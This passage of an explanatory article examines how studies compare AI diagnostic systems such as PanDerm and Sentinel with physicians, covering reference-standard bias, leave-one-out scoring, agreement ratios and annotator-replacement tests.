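The 68.2% probably leaves out physicians in their first year. The more experienced groups scored higher, so the overall average could hardly be as low as 65.9% if the 68.2% included first-year physicians. Anriot and colleagues report that the image-only PanDerm matched physicians with three to ten years of experience.

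PanDerm scored about six points higher than the average physician and two points lower than the average expert. The experts' scores had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, which is larger than PanDerm's two-point gap with them. If their scores followed a bell curve, PanDerm's average would have been higher than about 36% of them. Some of the variation among experts came from chance differences in the 100 cases each one received.

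The ranking changed on the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, as 0.82 for the image-only PanDerm and 0.65 for physicians. PanDerm's specificity was 94%, compared with 65% for physicians. The most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity, so they would miss the fewest cancers. Many patients would consider that more important than avoiding an unnecessary biopsy.

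These figures imply a sensitivity of about 70% for PanDerm and 65% for physicians as a whole. Dermatology Times instead reports that physicians had the higher sensitivity, and the difference is too large to come from rounding.

The meaning of the two-point difference depends on the reference standard, which the abstract doesn't state. If biopsies established the cancer diagnoses, the experts' lead is evidence that they recognised more cancers correctly. If a panel of experts diagnosed some of the lesions from the images, experienced physicians would have had an advantage simply because they think like the panel. Baltay and colleagues warn that the usual statistical methods for reader studies allow for differences between readers and between cases, but a biased reference can still distort the result.

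Extra information made PanDerm perform worse, although it normally helps physicians. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, quotes the researchers as saying this was probably because the test photographs were taken from further away than the close-ups used in training. Many of the cancers both versions missed seemed to be on areas such as the palms and soles. Most of the physicians were French and few of the patients had darker skin, so the ranking could differ with other physicians or patients.

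In an earlier test, reported in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians sorted dermatoscope images of pigmented lesions into seven classes. They were right 69% of the time alone and 80% with PanDerm's help, while PanDerm alone scored 81%. Its lead over unaided clinicians was 12 percentage points in that study and six in the later one. The two tests used different cases and clinicians, so neither lead is a general measure of how PanDerm compares with doctors.

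### Keeping the comparison doctor out of the reference

The simplest way to make a comparison fairer is to recruit doctors who did not help set the reference standard, as the chest X-ray study did. Elangovan and colleagues could not recruit such doctors for about 200,000 mammogram results, so they simulated an extra doctor by picking one of the reference labels at random. Where the original doctors had agreed, the simulated doctor automatically scored 100%, which exaggerated the human lead over the AI system.

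If every available reader is on the panel, researchers can score each reader in turn, along with the AI system, against a reference built from the other readers. Dolphin and Knowles used this method, called leave-one-out scoring, with the three SCIN dermatologists. *ConfTriage* (2026) compared each radiologist's rating of a lung nodule with the median of the other radiologists' ratings. It excluded nodules rated in the middle of the scale, which probably made the test easier.

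Leave-one-out scoring stops dermatologists from being scored against their own votes, but the remaining panel is smaller and may tie. For the plaque, leaving out one of three dermatologists and breaking ties at random gives the same expected scores as a single-clinician reference, 60% for the system and 46% for the dermatologist. The choice of panel can still matter, and Olayinka cites a breast-pathology study in which it strongly affected an AI system's measured accuracy.

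Comparisons can also be unequal in other ways. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested Sentinel, a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 that uses patients' home blood pressure, oxygen or weight readings to decide how urgently they need attention. Under leave-one-out scoring, it identified 97.5% of emergencies, compared with 60.0% for individual clinicians. But Sentinel could search the patient's records, whereas the clinicians saw prepared summaries. It also rated 22.5% of readings as more urgent than the panel did and only 8.1% as less urgent. A system that raises more alarms will usually catch more emergencies, so higher sensitivity alone doesn't show better judgement. The researchers work for the company that makes Sentinel.

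### Comparing agreement with agreement

Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, in *Discrepancy Ratio*, proposed judging a model's disagreement with experts in light of how much the experts disagree with each other. A related measure turns this into a ratio of agreement:

agreement ratio = (average agreement between the model and each reader) / (average agreement between pairs of readers)

A ratio above 1 means that the model agrees with the readers more than they agree with each other. For the plaque, the system that answers "psoriasis" has a ratio of 0.60/0.46, or 1.3. Daks and colleagues report that their models exceeded the best experts on two medical imaging tasks. On this kind of measure, a model can exceed the best experts by being closer to the group than any single expert is, even if the group is wrong.

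The version in *Learn2Agree* (2021) uses Cohen's kappa and passes each value through a function that keeps it positive. This function compresses differences. If a model's kappa with the readers were 0.6 and theirs with each other were 0.4, the ratio would be only about 1.08, instead of 1.5. Kappa's correction for chance removes the lead of a system that answers "psoriasis" to every case in a set of similar plaques, but it would not remove the lead of one that gives the readers' majority answer for each case.

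*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a pass-or-fail test of whether a model can replace a human reader. The test leaves out one reader at a time and checks, case by case, whether the model or that reader is closer to the remaining readers. Each one's rate is the share of cases in which it does at least as well as the other. The model beats a reader if its rate is significantly higher than the reader's rate minus an allowance for the cost of human work. It passes if it beats at least half the readers.

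Calderon and colleagues give the model an allowance of 20 percentage points when the readers are experts. If an expert did at least as well as the model on 80% of cases and the model did at least as well as the expert on 65%, the model could still win, given enough cases, so passing doesn't mean the model is better than the expert. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three readers and 50 to 100 cases.

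One of their tests used images of skin lesions that six trained annotators had scored for five features related to melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, won against all six annotators, while GPT-4o won against none. The models did better on colour than on shape features such as asymmetry. The test did not assess diagnosis, and newer models have replaced both.

Calderon and colleagues prove that a model can get the highest possible score by always giving the majority answer. On the plaque, a system that says "psoriasis" ties with the six dermatologists who said the same and beats the other four, whether or not the plaque is fungal. The test therefore rewards giving the majority answer, which is also what gave the system its lead at the start.

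The original test needs the same people to read every case, which doesn't happen in many datasets. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, instead replace one randomly chosen human answer per case with the model's answer and measure how the group's agreement changes. By default, the model passes if the data show that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of various kinds. Models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairs with a standard prompt and 47% with their best prompt. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then too little shared judgement to preserve. They also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of readers.

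### Splitting the results by agreement

Researchers can learn more by reporting scores separately for cases where the reference readers agreed and cases where they disagreed, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend. Researchers should also give the number of cases and the share of positive ones in each group, because a group with only six cases of enlarged heart, for example, is too small for a firm conclusion. In the Stanford skin collection, all three panel members agreed on 895 cases, which should be enough to compare an AI system with dermatologists on common conditions.

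Cases on which dermatologists disagree still matter because they may be the ones where a doctor most wants help. Researchers could score the majority answer of a second, separate panel alongside the individual dermatologists' answers. If a system beats the individuals but not the second panel, its advantage may come from combining many opinions. That could still be useful in a clinic with only one dermatologist, provided the majority is usually right about the kind of case the clinic sees.
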